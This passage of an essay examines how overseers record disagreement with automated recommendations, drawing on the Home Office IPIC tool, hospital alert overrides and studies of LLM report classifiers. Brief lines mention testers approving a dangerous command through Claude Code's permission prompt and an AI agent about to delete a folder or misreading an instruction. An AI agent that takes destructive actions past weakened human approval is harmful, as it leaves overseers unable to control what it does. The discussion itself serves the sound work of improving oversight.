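The share of choices that are automatic, $d$, equals the rate at which caseworkers choose a reason when it is at the top of the list minus the rate when it is lower down. If they choose "data error" 46% of the time when it is at the top and 28% when it is lower down, about 18% of all choices are automatic. Among the other choices, the true share of "data error" is 0.28 / 0.82, or about 34%.

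Each caseworker should see the options in the same order throughout, because people who click from memory would otherwise choose the wrong one. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40%, the researchers would need at least 350 overrides for each order, and more if caseworkers tend to repeat their choices. A benefits office with 200 overrides a year would take three and a half years to collect the 700 needed for two orders, while the largest site in the ten-site study recorded 700 about every five hours.

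## Whether having to give a reason discourages disagreement

The hospital studies of reason codes covered only people who went ahead with an override. Suppose a doctor starts to override an alert, sees that she has to give a reason, and cancels the order instead. The log would record her as agreeing with the alert. If having to give a reason makes people accept alerts more often, some disagreement goes unrecorded, and nobody can tell from the log how much.

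A required reason can distort the record through effort, noise or fear.

| What the requirement adds | What the caseworker may do | What the file then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Accept a recommendation she doubts | An ordinary acceptance |
| A box she has to fill | Reject it and type "x" | A rejection with a meaningless reason |
| Something her manager can hold against her | Reject it for the most respectable reason on the menu, or keep quiet and accept | A plausible reason, or an ordinary acceptance |

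An office could separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. Shortening the form should reduce the effort and probably the noise, but it won't reassure someone who is afraid of her manager. Hiding her name from the manager might reassure her without saving her any time.

The effort effect can make the record of rejections look better while caseworkers accept more wrong recommendations. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. When caseworkers don't have to fill in a form, they reject 90 recommendations, of which 60 are wrong and 30 are right. They feel sure about 40 of the wrong ones and unsure about the other 50 they reject. Then the office introduces a form, and caseworkers start accepting whenever they are unsure. They now reject only the 40 wrong recommendations they feel sure about. The manager sees fewer rejections, and the share that are correct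 has risen from 67% to 100%. But the number of wrong recommendations that caseworkers accept has risen from 40 to 60.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool that makes rejecting a recommendation more work than accepting it, at least on the screen. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), searches immigration records and recommends people for actions such as preparing their removal from the country. It applies fixed rules and does not learn from data. The Home Office first piloted it in 2016.

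Most public knowledge of IPIC comes from documents that campaigners and lawyers obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Privacy International, a London campaign group, describes them in detail in a formal complaint, *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025). A caseworker who opens a recommendation sees tabs on matters such as the person's family, vulnerability and barriers to removal, and then has three choices. The time limits below are for removals.

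| Choice | Explanation | Time to change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | None | 5 days |
| Reject | A reason from a menu, with an optional text box | 20 days |
| Put on hold | A reason from a menu | Until she accepts or rejects |

In IPIC, accepting a recommendation is the only choice that needs no explanation. Even a caseworker who just wants to ask her manager has to pick "manager escalation" from a menu. According to the training materials, the rejection reasons are meant to help find problems in the rules or the data. That is a sensible purpose, but IPIC collects nothing from an official who accepts a bad recommendation, even though she has come across the same problem.

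Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" and argues that they encourage rubber-stamping, especially when the Home Office is trying to clear a backlog. It says the longer time limit for rejections adds to the pressure. That part of the argument seems weaker, because an accepted case has to move on at some point and leaving a rejection open for longer does little harm to the person concerned. The limits also differ between types of case. For people whose EU Settlement Scheme applications have failed, both kinds of decision take effect when the next week's cases arrive.

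It is also unclear which choice takes more work overall. Staff have to update other databases after a rejection so that the tool does not recommend the same person again. After an acceptance, they have to enter the action in the main casework systems, which could easily take longer than picking a reason. Still, the menu of reasons appears at the moment of choice, when a tired caseworker is most likely to notice it.

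In its evaluation of the pilot, the Home Office noted a higher acceptance rate than under the previous way of working. Privacy International takes this as a sign of the risk, but it could equally mean that the tool found more suitable cases than staff had found by hand. Someone would have to reread accepted cases and count those that were wrongly accepted to tell which explanation is right. The Home Office says it checks a random sample from its rules and data every year. If those samples include accepted recommendations, it may already have the information it needs.

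The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often as their reason for rejecting, and recommended changing the menu. The Home Office blacked out every other option in the documents it released, so outsiders can't tell whether staff chose "not listed" because they were in a hurry or because the menu lacked the reasons they needed.

A related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, restricted disagreement more severely. It recommended that a person on immigration bail either keep a GPS ankle tag or switch to a handheld tracker. It could not recommend ending the tracking, and its review forms had no standard text for that decision. The Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023 and ended the tracking in 0.9% of them, or about 16 cases.

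The quality checks also gave caseworkers a reason to keep the ankle tag if they wanted to avoid doing a case twice. A checker could send a case back for amendment if the caseworker had moved someone to the handheld device, but could only send her a feedback report if she had kept the tag. The 0.9% does not prove that caseworkers kept the tag for this reason, since most of the people may have met the criteria for tracking. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter that mentions a recommendation from an automated support tool.

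### The Home Office's answer and the regulator's position

The Home Office says that IPIC only makes recommendations, and that the department encourages staff to reject any they think inappropriate and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, accepted this description in its *Decision notice* (2024). However, the ICO was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of its documents secret, not whether caseworkers reviewed recommendations properly.

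The Home Office's answer and the complaint can both be true. A manager can sincerely tell staff to reject bad recommendations while the screen makes accepting them slightly easier. Having no acceptance target removes one source of pressure, but managers can still run reports on everything their staff do in IPIC.

Privacy International filed its complaint on 18 August 2025 and asked the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims. As of May 2026, Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* recorded no ruling. In October, Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026) still listed IPIC among the tools that the immigration system was trying out or using.

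The law has changed since the complaint, with new rules on automated decisions taking effect on 5 February 2026, according to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Organisations now have more freedom to make such decisions but must offer safeguards, such as a way to contest the result. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. The human's part in a decision has to be active rather than tokenistic, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Requiring reasons only for rejections probably wouldn't fail that test by itself, because staff can still reject the AI's output, but it might count against an organisation whose staff rarely do.

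The regulator has since ruled on another Home Office system, whose users found it hard to report errors. In October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, a watch-list system for border control. Under the old system, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. Helios users could not correct records and had no dedicated way to report mistakes. Managers also told them to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the wrong record. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records.

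The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) announced a formal reprimand on 25 November 2026. The Home Office acknowledged that staff may not have reported some errors because they did not know how. Counting the reports would therefore have underestimated the errors, and the people stopped at the border for extra checks would have borne the consequences.

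### What doctors enter when they have no time

At the two Saudi hospitals where staff typed entries like "Gjgfh", requiring a reason often produced no useful information. Doctors there had to choose from a menu every time they overrode a medication alert. For 37.7% of the overrides they chose "no overridden reason selected", which satisfied the software without giving a reason. For most of the rest they chose "physician approved override".

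The menu had no entry for a fact about the patient, so a doctor who wanted to record one had to type it. Nine of the eleven entries stated only that a physician or pharmacist had reviewed, approved or dealt with something, and the other two were "other" and an entry for giving no reason. Most of the typed entries in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* were nonsense, so only about one override in a thousand has readable text. Some of that text was useful, such as a note that a patient was struggling with refills that fell due at different times and had received all the prescriptions that day. The hospital could have used that note to improve its alerts about duplicate drugs.

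These duplicate alerts made up 80% of the total. A doctor who prescribed 9 mg of warfarin by combining tablets of different strengths could set off several of them with one dose. The two hospitals' software produced about 4,700 alerts a day. If giving a reason took five seconds, doctors would have spent nearly 5,900 hours explaining all 4.2 million overrides in the study.

Most of the overrides with nonsense reasons may still have been sound. Two pharmacists checked 307 of them against patients' records and judged 79% appropriate. The sample heavily overrepresented rare alerts, so 79% is not an estimate for the hospitals as a whole. But a manager who dismissed every such override as careless would probably be wrong more often than right.

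Doctors overrode 95.2% of alerts, so there is little sign that the requirement to give a reason deterred them. However, the hospitals had no comparison period without the requirement, and choosing the top entry on a menu takes very little effort. A requirement that people can meet with one careless click probably leads more often to careless reasons than to withheld disagreement. It would have to be more burdensome to deter people.

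### Blame, bureaucracy and reports that go nowhere

Shortening the form does little for people who worry about who will read it. Doctors also have reasons for not reporting errors besides the fear of blame that hospital managers often cite. Waring (2005), in *Beyond Blame*, interviewed 28 specialist physicians in the UK during a two-year study. They confirmed that blame put them off reporting, but they also commonly thought it was pointless to report errors because they saw them as an inevitable part of medicine. Some disliked the paperwork, and some feared that managers would use incident data to control doctors' work.

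Anonymity would address only some of doctors' reasons for not reporting. It protects a doctor from personal blame, but managers can still use anonymous totals to tighten the rules for everyone. It also doesn't help a doctor who expects a report to change nothing. The evidence comes from interviews in one country, which show the reasons doctors gave but not how many reports each reason prevented.

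Anonymity rules out follow-up calls like those NASA's analysts make to pilots. It would also be difficult in an office that oversees an AI system, because the software records who clicked "reject" and, in a team of four, the manager can often guess. A more realistic option is to let a reviewer outside the team see the name and give the manager only totals.

Lack of feedback probably discourages reports too, as it may have done among the British anaesthetists. But a reply that only criticizes the reporter, like the one the Swedish signal technicians got, may discourage reporting more than no reply at all.

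Fear can also distort the reasons people do give. The caseworker in the benefits office might think a recommendation is unfair to the claimant but choose "data error" so that nobody accuses her of being soft on claimants. The developers would then search the data for a fault that isn't there.

### When the extra step protects people

There is a good case for making some overrides harder. In the Saudi hospitals, the pharmacists judged only 16 of 37 overrides of "new drug allergy" alerts appropriate. In the other 21, a doctor may have exposed a patient to anything from hives to a life-threatening reaction. A few seconds of extra effort seems worthwhile if it makes even some of those doctors look again. By contrast, all 18 overrides of an alert about switching from injections to tablets were appropriate, so requiring a reason there could only have wasted time.

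Requiring extra effort also doesn't stop people who are determined to disagree. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to decline "mandatory" investigations and still declined about a third of them. The requirement may have prevented some careless refusals, but nobody knows how many justified ones it prevented.

In the example of the 1,000 recommendations, the form stopped 30 mistaken rejections and 20 correct ones. The form was worth having only if a mistaken rejection does more than two thirds as much harm as a mistaken acceptance. This is easily true for an allergy alert, where a mistaken rejection may put a patient in intensive care. It may not hold when the system recommends stopping housing support, because a mistaken rejection costs the office some money until the next review, but someone could lose their home after a mistaken acceptance.

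So it makes more sense to ask people for a reason when they choose an option that could seriously harm someone, whether or not the computer recommended it. A doctor would explain why she is prescribing a drug despite a recorded allergy, and a caseworker would explain why she is stopping a payment. The person affected could then read the explanation and challenge it.

By this standard, IPIC requires the wrong officials to explain their decisions. Accepting a recommendation can move someone closer to detention or removal, while rejecting it usually leaves their situation unchanged. The Home Office could reply that a wrong rejection might leave a dangerous offender free. That is a fair reason to require an explanation in such cases, but not to let officials accept every recommendation without one.

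### Making it as easy to object as to accept

The most obvious remedy is to ask for a reason both when staff accept a recommendation and when they override it, or to ask for none in either case. If an office with 1,000 recommendations and 200 overrides a year asked for a reason every time, it would collect 1,000 reasons instead of 200, and many of the 800 new ones would probably just read "agree". Asking for no reasons would remove the deterrent to disagreeing, but the office would have no record of why staff overrode recommendations.

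A compromise is to ask for a reason on a random quarter of acceptances and a random quarter of rejections. Accepting and rejecting then take the same effort on average, and the office asks for only 250 reasons. But rare faults can be missed. If three of the rejections involved a namesake's payslip, there is a 42% chance that the software would not ask about any of them. An optional comment box on every decision would reduce the risk of missing such faults, since a caseworker who has just found a payslip from the wrong Daniel Reyes may well want to mention it.

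Making agreement and disagreement take equal effort won't make people pay attention, either. Most of Anthropic's paid testers let a dangerous command through, even though Claude Code's permission log has no field for a reason.

Another remedy is to let people act first and explain later. The caseworker would reject the recommendation with one click, the payment would continue, and the software would prompt her for a reason at the end of the day, with the payslip on the screen to remind her. Pilots do this when they report to NASA after a flight. A delay is most useful when the decision is urgent, such as stopping an AI agent before it deletes a folder. It helps less when the effort of explaining is what discourages people, because the caseworker knows she will have to explain later. Some people will also never give their reasons. IPIC could easily adopt this approach, since it already holds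 most decisions for days before anyone acts on them.

An office could compare these remedies in training, where it knows which recommendations are wrong. It would randomly assign each caseworker a form that asks for a reason for accepting a recommendation, for rejecting one, for both or for neither. It would then count the wrong recommendations they accept and the right ones they reject, because a form that reduces one kind of mistake may increase the other. It could also measure how much of the effect comes from fear by telling half of each group that their manager will read the reasons.

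A large office could run such an experiment. Like the test of menu order, it would need about 700 cases to detect a difference between 30% and 40%, but here the recommendation has to be wrong in all 700. If one training recommendation in ten is wrong, the caseworkers would have to review 7,000 cases. At two minutes per case, 40 caseworkers would need about six hours each. The office could save time by making half the recommendations wrong, but the caseworkers would soon notice and start rejecting far more than they do at work.

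## Combining many objections without losing the rare important one

If caseworkers object freely and write clear comments, an agency with many offices may collect thousands of objections, while its developers have time to fix only a few faults a month. Grouping the objections and starting with the largest group works well for common faults, but it puts faults that few people have noticed last, even if each instance could cause someone to lose their home.

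Totals also depend on who objects. In the intensive care study, only 22 clinicians ever chose "Inaccurate warning". In the benefits office, one caseworker might object 60 times to rents rounded to the nearest euro, while nine colleagues each object once to an outdated tenancy agreement. The rounding ranks first if the office counts objections (60 to 9), but second if it counts people (1 to 9). But if only one caseworker ever checks dates of birth, counting people will rank her objections last.

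People also copy one another. When an American federal agency proposes a rule, anyone can comment, and campaign groups hand out template letters that supporters submit with few or no changes. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments from the past decade. The telecommunications regulator received 30.6 million of them, including about 25 million in a single 2017 proceeding on internet regulation. The researchers used software to group near-identical comments, then analysed one representative comment from each group. They could link about 18% of all comments to a response from the agency, but when they counted groups instead, they could link between 27% and 87%, depending on the agency.

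Grouping copied comments can hide details, because a supporter may add a sentence about their own case that the representative comment lacks. Similar comments may also have been written independently. Ten caseworkers who each type "wrong address" have probably seen ten wrong addresses. An agency would do better to show the number of objections, people and cases beside each group than to reduce the group to a single entry.

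The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, ranked its alerts by count. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, found that 11 of about 1,500 alerts produced nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. This is a good reason to review those 11 first. But when a panel of more than 30 experts discussed the eight whose counts were steady, it attributed four to regulatory requirements, so the hospital could not easily switch them off.

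Overrides of an alert about isolating infectious patients rose sharply in April 2023, but the counts didn't show why, and the panel wasn't familiar with the alert. Interviews with staff pointed to several causes, including the end of universal masking for COVID-19. An alert that misfired for one patient a month would probably never have reached the panel.

### What irritated doctors typed

*Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that comments can expose hidden faults. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student researcher noticed by chance that some doctors sounded frustrated in the comments they typed when overriding alerts. The team then looked at all 282 rules that had shown staff an alert between May 2015 and March 2017. Of these, 120 had at least ten comments each, and those 120 had 36,369 comments in total.

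One researcher read a random sample of up to 50 comments for each of the 120 rules, 4,868 in total, and could check them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. The researcher classed a rule as broken if at least one alert had appeared when it should not have under the rule's stated logic, and as improvable if the logic was working but did not account for something important in the chart. A second researcher reviewed these classifications, and the two settled any disagreements by discussion.

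They found 62 broken rules and 13 that could be improved. Together, these made up 62.5% of the rules they examined and 27% of all the rules in use, far more than they had expected.

One broken rule concerned digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when a patient's potassium is low. The alert was meant to appear if the potassium level was below 3.0 or if the patient had had no potassium test in the past 90 days. Doctors objected that the level was 4.3, or that the patient had been tested. The alert appeared wrongly because the potassium field sometimes held a word such as "hemolyzed" (blood cells had burst in the sample) instead of a number. The rule could not read the word as a safe result, so it triggered the alert.

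The hospital changed the rule to require a numeric result below 3.0, and weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Fixing the fault may not account for the whole drop, because the new logic, as the paper describes it, also leaves out patients with no recent test.

Two other rules had similar flaws. One recommended a beta blocker, a common type of heart drug, for patients who were already taking one called carvedilol, because the drug database listed carvedilol under a different class. The other prompted doctors to check the blood level of cyclosporine, an immune suppressant, in patients who used it only as eye drops.

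A chart of alerts over time might never have revealed these faults. Such charts show sudden changes, but a rule that has been wrong since its first day can produce a steady count.

### How well irritation predicts a fault

Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways of deciding which rules to check first. The simplest ranked rules by the share of their alerts that drew a comment. The second ranked them by the share of their comments that contained words, phrases or punctuation from a list of signs of irritation. For the third, a researcher labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program, learned from the words in those comments to label the rest.

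Two measures show how well a ranking works. Precision is the share of the items at the top of the list that are really faulty:

$$\text{precision at } n = \frac{\text{faulty rules among the first } n}{n}$$

AUC ("area under the curve") describes the whole list. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.5. The 75 faulty rules, counting the improvable ones, and 45 sound ones make 75 × 45 = 3,375 pairs. The list of irritated words put the faulty rule higher in 2,439 of them, so its AUC was 2,439 / 3,375, or 0.723.

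| Ranking | Faulty in first 10 | Faulty in first 20 | Faulty in first 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, on average | 6.3 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of alerts with a comment | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Irritated words | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Trained classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |

Ranking rules by how often their alerts drew a comment was no better than chance at finding faulty rules, and the top 20 were worse than 20 picked at random. This may be because doctors often use the comment box for ordinary clinical notes, so a rule can attract many comments without being faulty.

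The list of irritated words did nearly as well as the classifier with much less work. It found 16 out of 20, but a random choice would have found 12 or 13. The team built the list partly from the comments being ranked, so it may do worse at another hospital. If only one rule in 20 were faulty, a ranking with the same AUC would give staff many more false leads.

Reviewers also can't tell much about an objection's importance from how irritated it sounds. The caseworker who wrote that the payslip belonged to another Daniel Reyes was calm and precise, so a search for exclamation marks and insults would miss her comment.

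The study left out the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, where rare faults are likely to be. A fault that drew a single comment could appear in the results only if it affected a rule with at least ten comments. The team also based its verdicts on reading comments, so the rankings predicted the faults that commenters had noticed. The team did not compare comments with coded reasons, so the study can't show whether a menu of codes would have exposed the same 75 rules.

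The comments averaged 25 characters and about 55 came in each day, so hospital staff began reading all of them instead of using either ranking to decide which to skip. A daily email highlighted the irritated ones.

### When one comment is enough

Daily reading can work at a larger scale. *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes it at the same Boston group, by then called Mass General Brigham, and at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. Between January 2019 and June 2022, staff at the two systems typed 623,270 comments when overriding alerts, or about 500 a day in total.

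One comment read that a heart surgery patient had "already received beta blocker". The team found that the drug was carvedilol, which was again missing from the rule's list of beta blockers. After they added it, the alert appeared 97% less often.

A feedback button on the alerts revealed another fault. When a patient had no "primary team" on record, an alert prompted the doctor to add one. A user at a community hospital reported that this alert was unhelpful. The hospital was too small to assign patients to teams, so the alert appeared for every patient there. This hospital's overrides would have been easy to miss in a total for the whole group.

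Rubins and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations and did not measure how many faults their readers overlooked. Many of the comments they read were not about faults. In a random sample of 200 comments from both channels, 19% said the alert was wrong about the patient and 22% gave a clinical reason for the override.

### Programs that read reports

An agency that receives tens of thousands of comments a day would need software to do the first reading. Researchers have tested such software mostly on hospital incident reports, and it has usually done best on the categories that are easiest to find anyway.

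Wang, Coiera and colleagues (2017), in *Using multiclass classification to automate the identification of patient safety incident reports*, trained programs on Australian reports. The programs classified each report by the words it contained, ignoring their order. On reports from a second reporting system, they found 91% of the falls but only 9 of 22 infections and 3 of 14 cases of a patient deteriorating.

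Their results for severity show why low precision can be acceptable. In one test, 25 of 4,837 reports described incidents of extreme risk. The program found 21 of them with a precision of only 11%, so it must have flagged about 188 reports. Someone reading 188 reports chosen at random would have seen about one extreme-risk incident. When the researchers checked the errors, they found 18 patient deaths that people had failed to put in the extreme category.

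Later programs took word order and context into account. Chen, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Machine Learning Approach with Human-AI Collaboration for Automated Classification*, applied one to maternity reports from an American hospital, and it classified 75% of the test reports correctly. But the hospital used 25 event types, and the researchers trained and tested the program only on the seven most common. The other 18 types made up 27% of the reports, and the program would misclassify all of them. It would be right about 55% of the time on the hospital's full mix of reports (0.75 × 0.73).

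Chen and colleagues found a way to spot choices the program was more likely to get wrong. Two reviewers looked at the words that had most influenced each choice. The program was right 84% of the time when at least one of those words was relevant to the type it chose, and 52% of the time when none was. An agency could send the cases with no relevant words to a person.

A program that works at one site may fail at another. In *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports*, Beidler, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained programs to pick out serious incidents in radiotherapy. A simple word-based program reached an AUC of 0.82 on reports from the researchers' own institution but 0.42, worse than chance, on an international collection. A language model trained on medical text reached 0.56 on the international collection, and 0.78 after further training on some of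 its reports. The definition of a serious incident differed between the two collections, which probably explains part of the drop.

Even with the improved model, staff who read only the top-ranked 20% of the international reports would have seen 18 of the 39 serious ones, and staff who read the top half would have seen 31. An agency that adopts another agency's program should therefore test it first on its own comments, and should still expect to miss some serious cases.

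General-purpose language models have since made it much easier to sort reports into broad categories. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on deciding whether Swedish incident reports concerned a medication error. The model agreed with expert pharmacists on 96% of 200 reports. When it had to choose among eight kinds of medication error, overall agreement fell to 76.5%, and agreement on the rarest kinds could be much lower.

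More than 500 staff had labelled the older reports inconsistently, and when the model learned from those examples, it matched the manual labels only about half the time. It did better after the researchers added the informal rules that experienced pharmacists used to its instructions. They also had the model answer six times for each report and propose sending the report to a person when the answers split 3–3 or 4–2. This should catch many doubtful cases, but the model can still give the same wrong answer all six times.

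Ambiguous reports remain difficult. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 15 language models could tell if invented hospital incidents fell under Minnesota's list of 29 events that hospitals must report to the state. Some cases were complete and clear. In others, the facts were known but the policy didn't settle the question, so the right answer was "uncertain".

| Model | Correct on complete cases | Correct on ambiguous cases |
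|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.8% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.6% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.0% | 7.8% |

GPT-5 called 72% of the ambiguous cases reportable. Calling too many cases reportable is the safer mistake if the aim is to avoid losing a serious fault, but too many false alarms would leave staff with as much to read as before. The table also shows that scores on clear cases reveal little, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are less than one percentage point apart on those. Newer models may well handle ambiguity better, but an agency would need to test them on its own ambiguous comments to know.

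Language models also make it easy to re-sort old reports. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, researchers had a model recode reports about faulty medical devices using a list of 487 problem codes, without showing it the codes that manufacturers had originally chosen.

### What a summary leaves out

A manager may prefer to skip categories and ask a language model to summarise all the comments. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with opinions on public questions. Eighteen models summarised people's written views, and a separate program, trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person.

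People who thought most Americans disagreed with them scored lower than the rest, by up to 0.08 on a question about tariffs and about 0.02 on one about AI. Opinions that software flagged as unusual scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower. Random groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps.

The gaps are small, and the scoring program's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). The average also can't show whether a summary mentioned a particular view. Similarly, *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites earlier work in which summaries with similar overall meaning could still suppress minority views.

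It would be a mistake for a summary to give faults space in proportion to how many people report them. If three comments in 2,000 report that the system has confused people with the same name, a summary that gives them 0.15% of its length will probably leave out the fault. Proportional space is easier to defend for opinions, since a view held by three people in 2,000 arguably deserves very little.

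Sorting comments into themes can also lose rare but important objections. In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026), people produced 19 themes and a language model produced 10. The model placed items one at a time into a growing set of themes, and the paper suggests, without having tested it, that this favours existing themes. Ten themes may be enough for many purposes, but a model working this way could easily group a comment about a namesake's payslip with 500 earlier comments about missing payslips.

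Language models also overlook passages that people think matter. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), two versions of GPT-4o, now an old model, both missed 44% of the interview passages that human analysts had picked out. The analysts' choices aren't the only reasonable ones, so some of the missed passages may not have been important.

An agency can limit these losses by linking each line of a summary to the comments it is based on and by letting the program leave a comment ungrouped. Staff could then read the ungrouped comments directly.

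### What patients saw and staff did not

A second group of people looking for faults helps, because no way of sorting objections can recover a fault that no overseer noticed. In *Getting the whole story*, Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues (2021) compared five years of patients' complaints at a large London hospital with the incident reports its staff had filed. They found only 446 events that appeared in both the 5,265 complaints and the 81,077 staff reports. These events featured in 7.6% of the complaints and 0.6% of the staff reports.

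Some of the difference is expected, because patients also complain about rudeness or poor communication, which staff may not regard as incidents. But in 363 cases, staff had filed a report about the same patient during the same period of care that described a different event from the complaint. Staff might have missed more events without prompting, since patients' concerns had led to 123 of the staff reports on the 446 shared events.

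The hospital was 5.8 times more likely to class shared events as Serious Incidents, its category for events that need a full response, than other events reported by staff. But patients and staff often disagreed about how serious the shared events were. Patients described major harm or death in 78 of them, and staff had recorded 69% of those as near misses or as causing little or no harm. The study did not try to determine who was right. Patients may know about consequences that appeared months later, or may blame the hospital for a complication that nobody could have prevented.

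The benefits agency could compare caseworkers' objections with claimants' complaints and appeals in the same way. A claimant who loses his housing support over another man's payslip knows that he never worked for that employer. If the caseworker accepted the recommendation and the claimant then complains, the agency learns of an error that could never appear in its override log. Cases with both an objection and a complaint would make a short list worth reading in full.

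The matching needs checking. In the London study, 107 of the 909 initial links between complaints and staff reports led to the wrong patient, for example one with the same name.

### Finding three comments among 2,000

Suppose the benefits agency collects 2,000 comments in a year and a program sorts them perfectly.

| Subject of the comment | Comments |
|---|---|
| Old address | 900 |
| Missing income document | 520 |
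| Outdated rent | 310 |
| Wrong household size | 190 |
| Twelve smaller subjects | 77 in total |
| Document belongs to a namesake | 3 |

A manager who works down this list and fixes the four largest faults will have dealt with 96% of the comments, but not the three about namesakes, which rank last of 17 subjects. If the program makes mistakes, it may file those three under missing income documents, and namesakes will not appear on the list at all.

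Suppose staff also have time to read 200 comments, about a day's work. If they choose all 200 at random, each namesake comment has a 10% chance of being picked, and the chance of seeing at least one of the three is about 27% (1 − 0.9³).

They could instead read 100 random comments and the 100 most unlike the rest. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used a method that would suit this. Software turns each comment into a list of numbers, so that comments with similar meanings lie close together. It then checks whether each comment has more empty space around it than its 20 nearest neighbours do. Three similar comments about namesakes would lie close to one another but far from most of their 20 neighbours, so they could still stand out. The software compares comments within each subject, which would help if those three had been grouped with comments about missing documents.

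How well this works depends on the chance that the software puts a namesake comment on its list of 100. Assume that chance is 60%. The random 100 then come from the remaining 1,900 comments, so a comment that the software passes over still has a 5.3% chance of being read. If the software's successes and failures on the three comments are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - (0.40 \times 0.947)^3 \approx 0.95.$$

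But the three comments describe the same fault, perhaps in similar words, so the software might list all of them or none. In that case the chance is 0.60 + 0.40 × (1 − 0.947³), or about 66%.

| What staff read | Chance of seeing a namesake comment |
|---|---|
| Only comments about the four largest subjects | 0% |
| 200 random comments | 27% |
| 100 random comments and the 100 most unusual | 66% to 95% |

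If the software never lists a namesake comment, the mixed plan has only a 15% chance of success, and the agency would have done better to read 200 comments at random. If the software lists either all three comments or none, the mixed plan is better as long as the chance of it listing all three is above about 14%.

The agency can estimate the chance that the software will list a comment about a rare fault by adding 20 old comments about known rare faults to the file and counting how many it lists. Twelve out of 20 would suggest 60%, although with so few comments the true figure could be from about 36% to 81%.

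Many unusual comments will be unusual for trivial reasons. In the deliberation study, people described how AI had changed their lives, and one of the answers the software singled out was about brewing kombucha. A reader can dismiss such a comment in seconds. Recognising the important one is harder. A reader who doesn't know that the system matches documents by name might mistake the Reyes comment for a report of a filing error.

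The random 100 comments remain useful even if the software works well, because only they can show how common a fault is. If 45 of them concern old addresses, roughly 45% of all the comments do. They are much weaker evidence that a fault is absent, because one behind nearly 60 of the 2,000 comments would still have about a 5% chance of not appearing among them.

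## Whether a list written in advance can describe new failures of AI

The agency's table had a row for comments about namesakes only because someone had already thought of that category. Nobody will have thought of a category for a fault that first appears next month. This mattered less for hospital alerts, because a written rule that failed to account for the drug carvedilol had the same gap until someone changed it. A learned model may fail differently after each update, and sometimes between updates as the people it is used on change. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of AI devices for radiology in which 44.9% had received a new software version. It also cites a model used across the Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over time.

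A caseworker who meets a new kind of failure may find no option on the list that fits. Perhaps more often, she will find one that fits loosely, as "data error" did when the payslip belonged to a different Daniel Reyes. If she chooses that option, the count for "other" doesn't rise, and the manager has no sign that the list is out of date.

### Jabin's four limits

Some of this may be impossible to fix with a better list. *Understanding the Limits of Patient Safety Classification Systems* (Jabin, 2026) discusses a doctor who orders a drug on a computer. The screen design and the ward's workflow let the same order go in twice, and someone corrects it before it does harm. Depending on the list, a coder might call this a medication error, a user's mistake, a workflow problem or a software design fault. Jabin, who studies the safety of health technology, argues that any such code loses four things.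 The last column applies the same reasoning to AI failures.

| What the code loses | The duplicate order | A failure of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| How the parts interacted | The screen and the ward's routine together let the second order through | An agent misreads an instruction, the permission prompt shows half the command, and a busy developer approves it |
| The sequence | The record starts when someone notices the duplicate | A model's false alarms increase month by month, but each one looks like an ordinary mistake |
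| Scale and spread | Other wards with the same screen file separate incidents | An update breaks document matching in 40 offices, and each office records one or two data errors |
| The part that design played in a user's mistake | "User error" | A doctor misreads a risk score because of the way the screen presents it |

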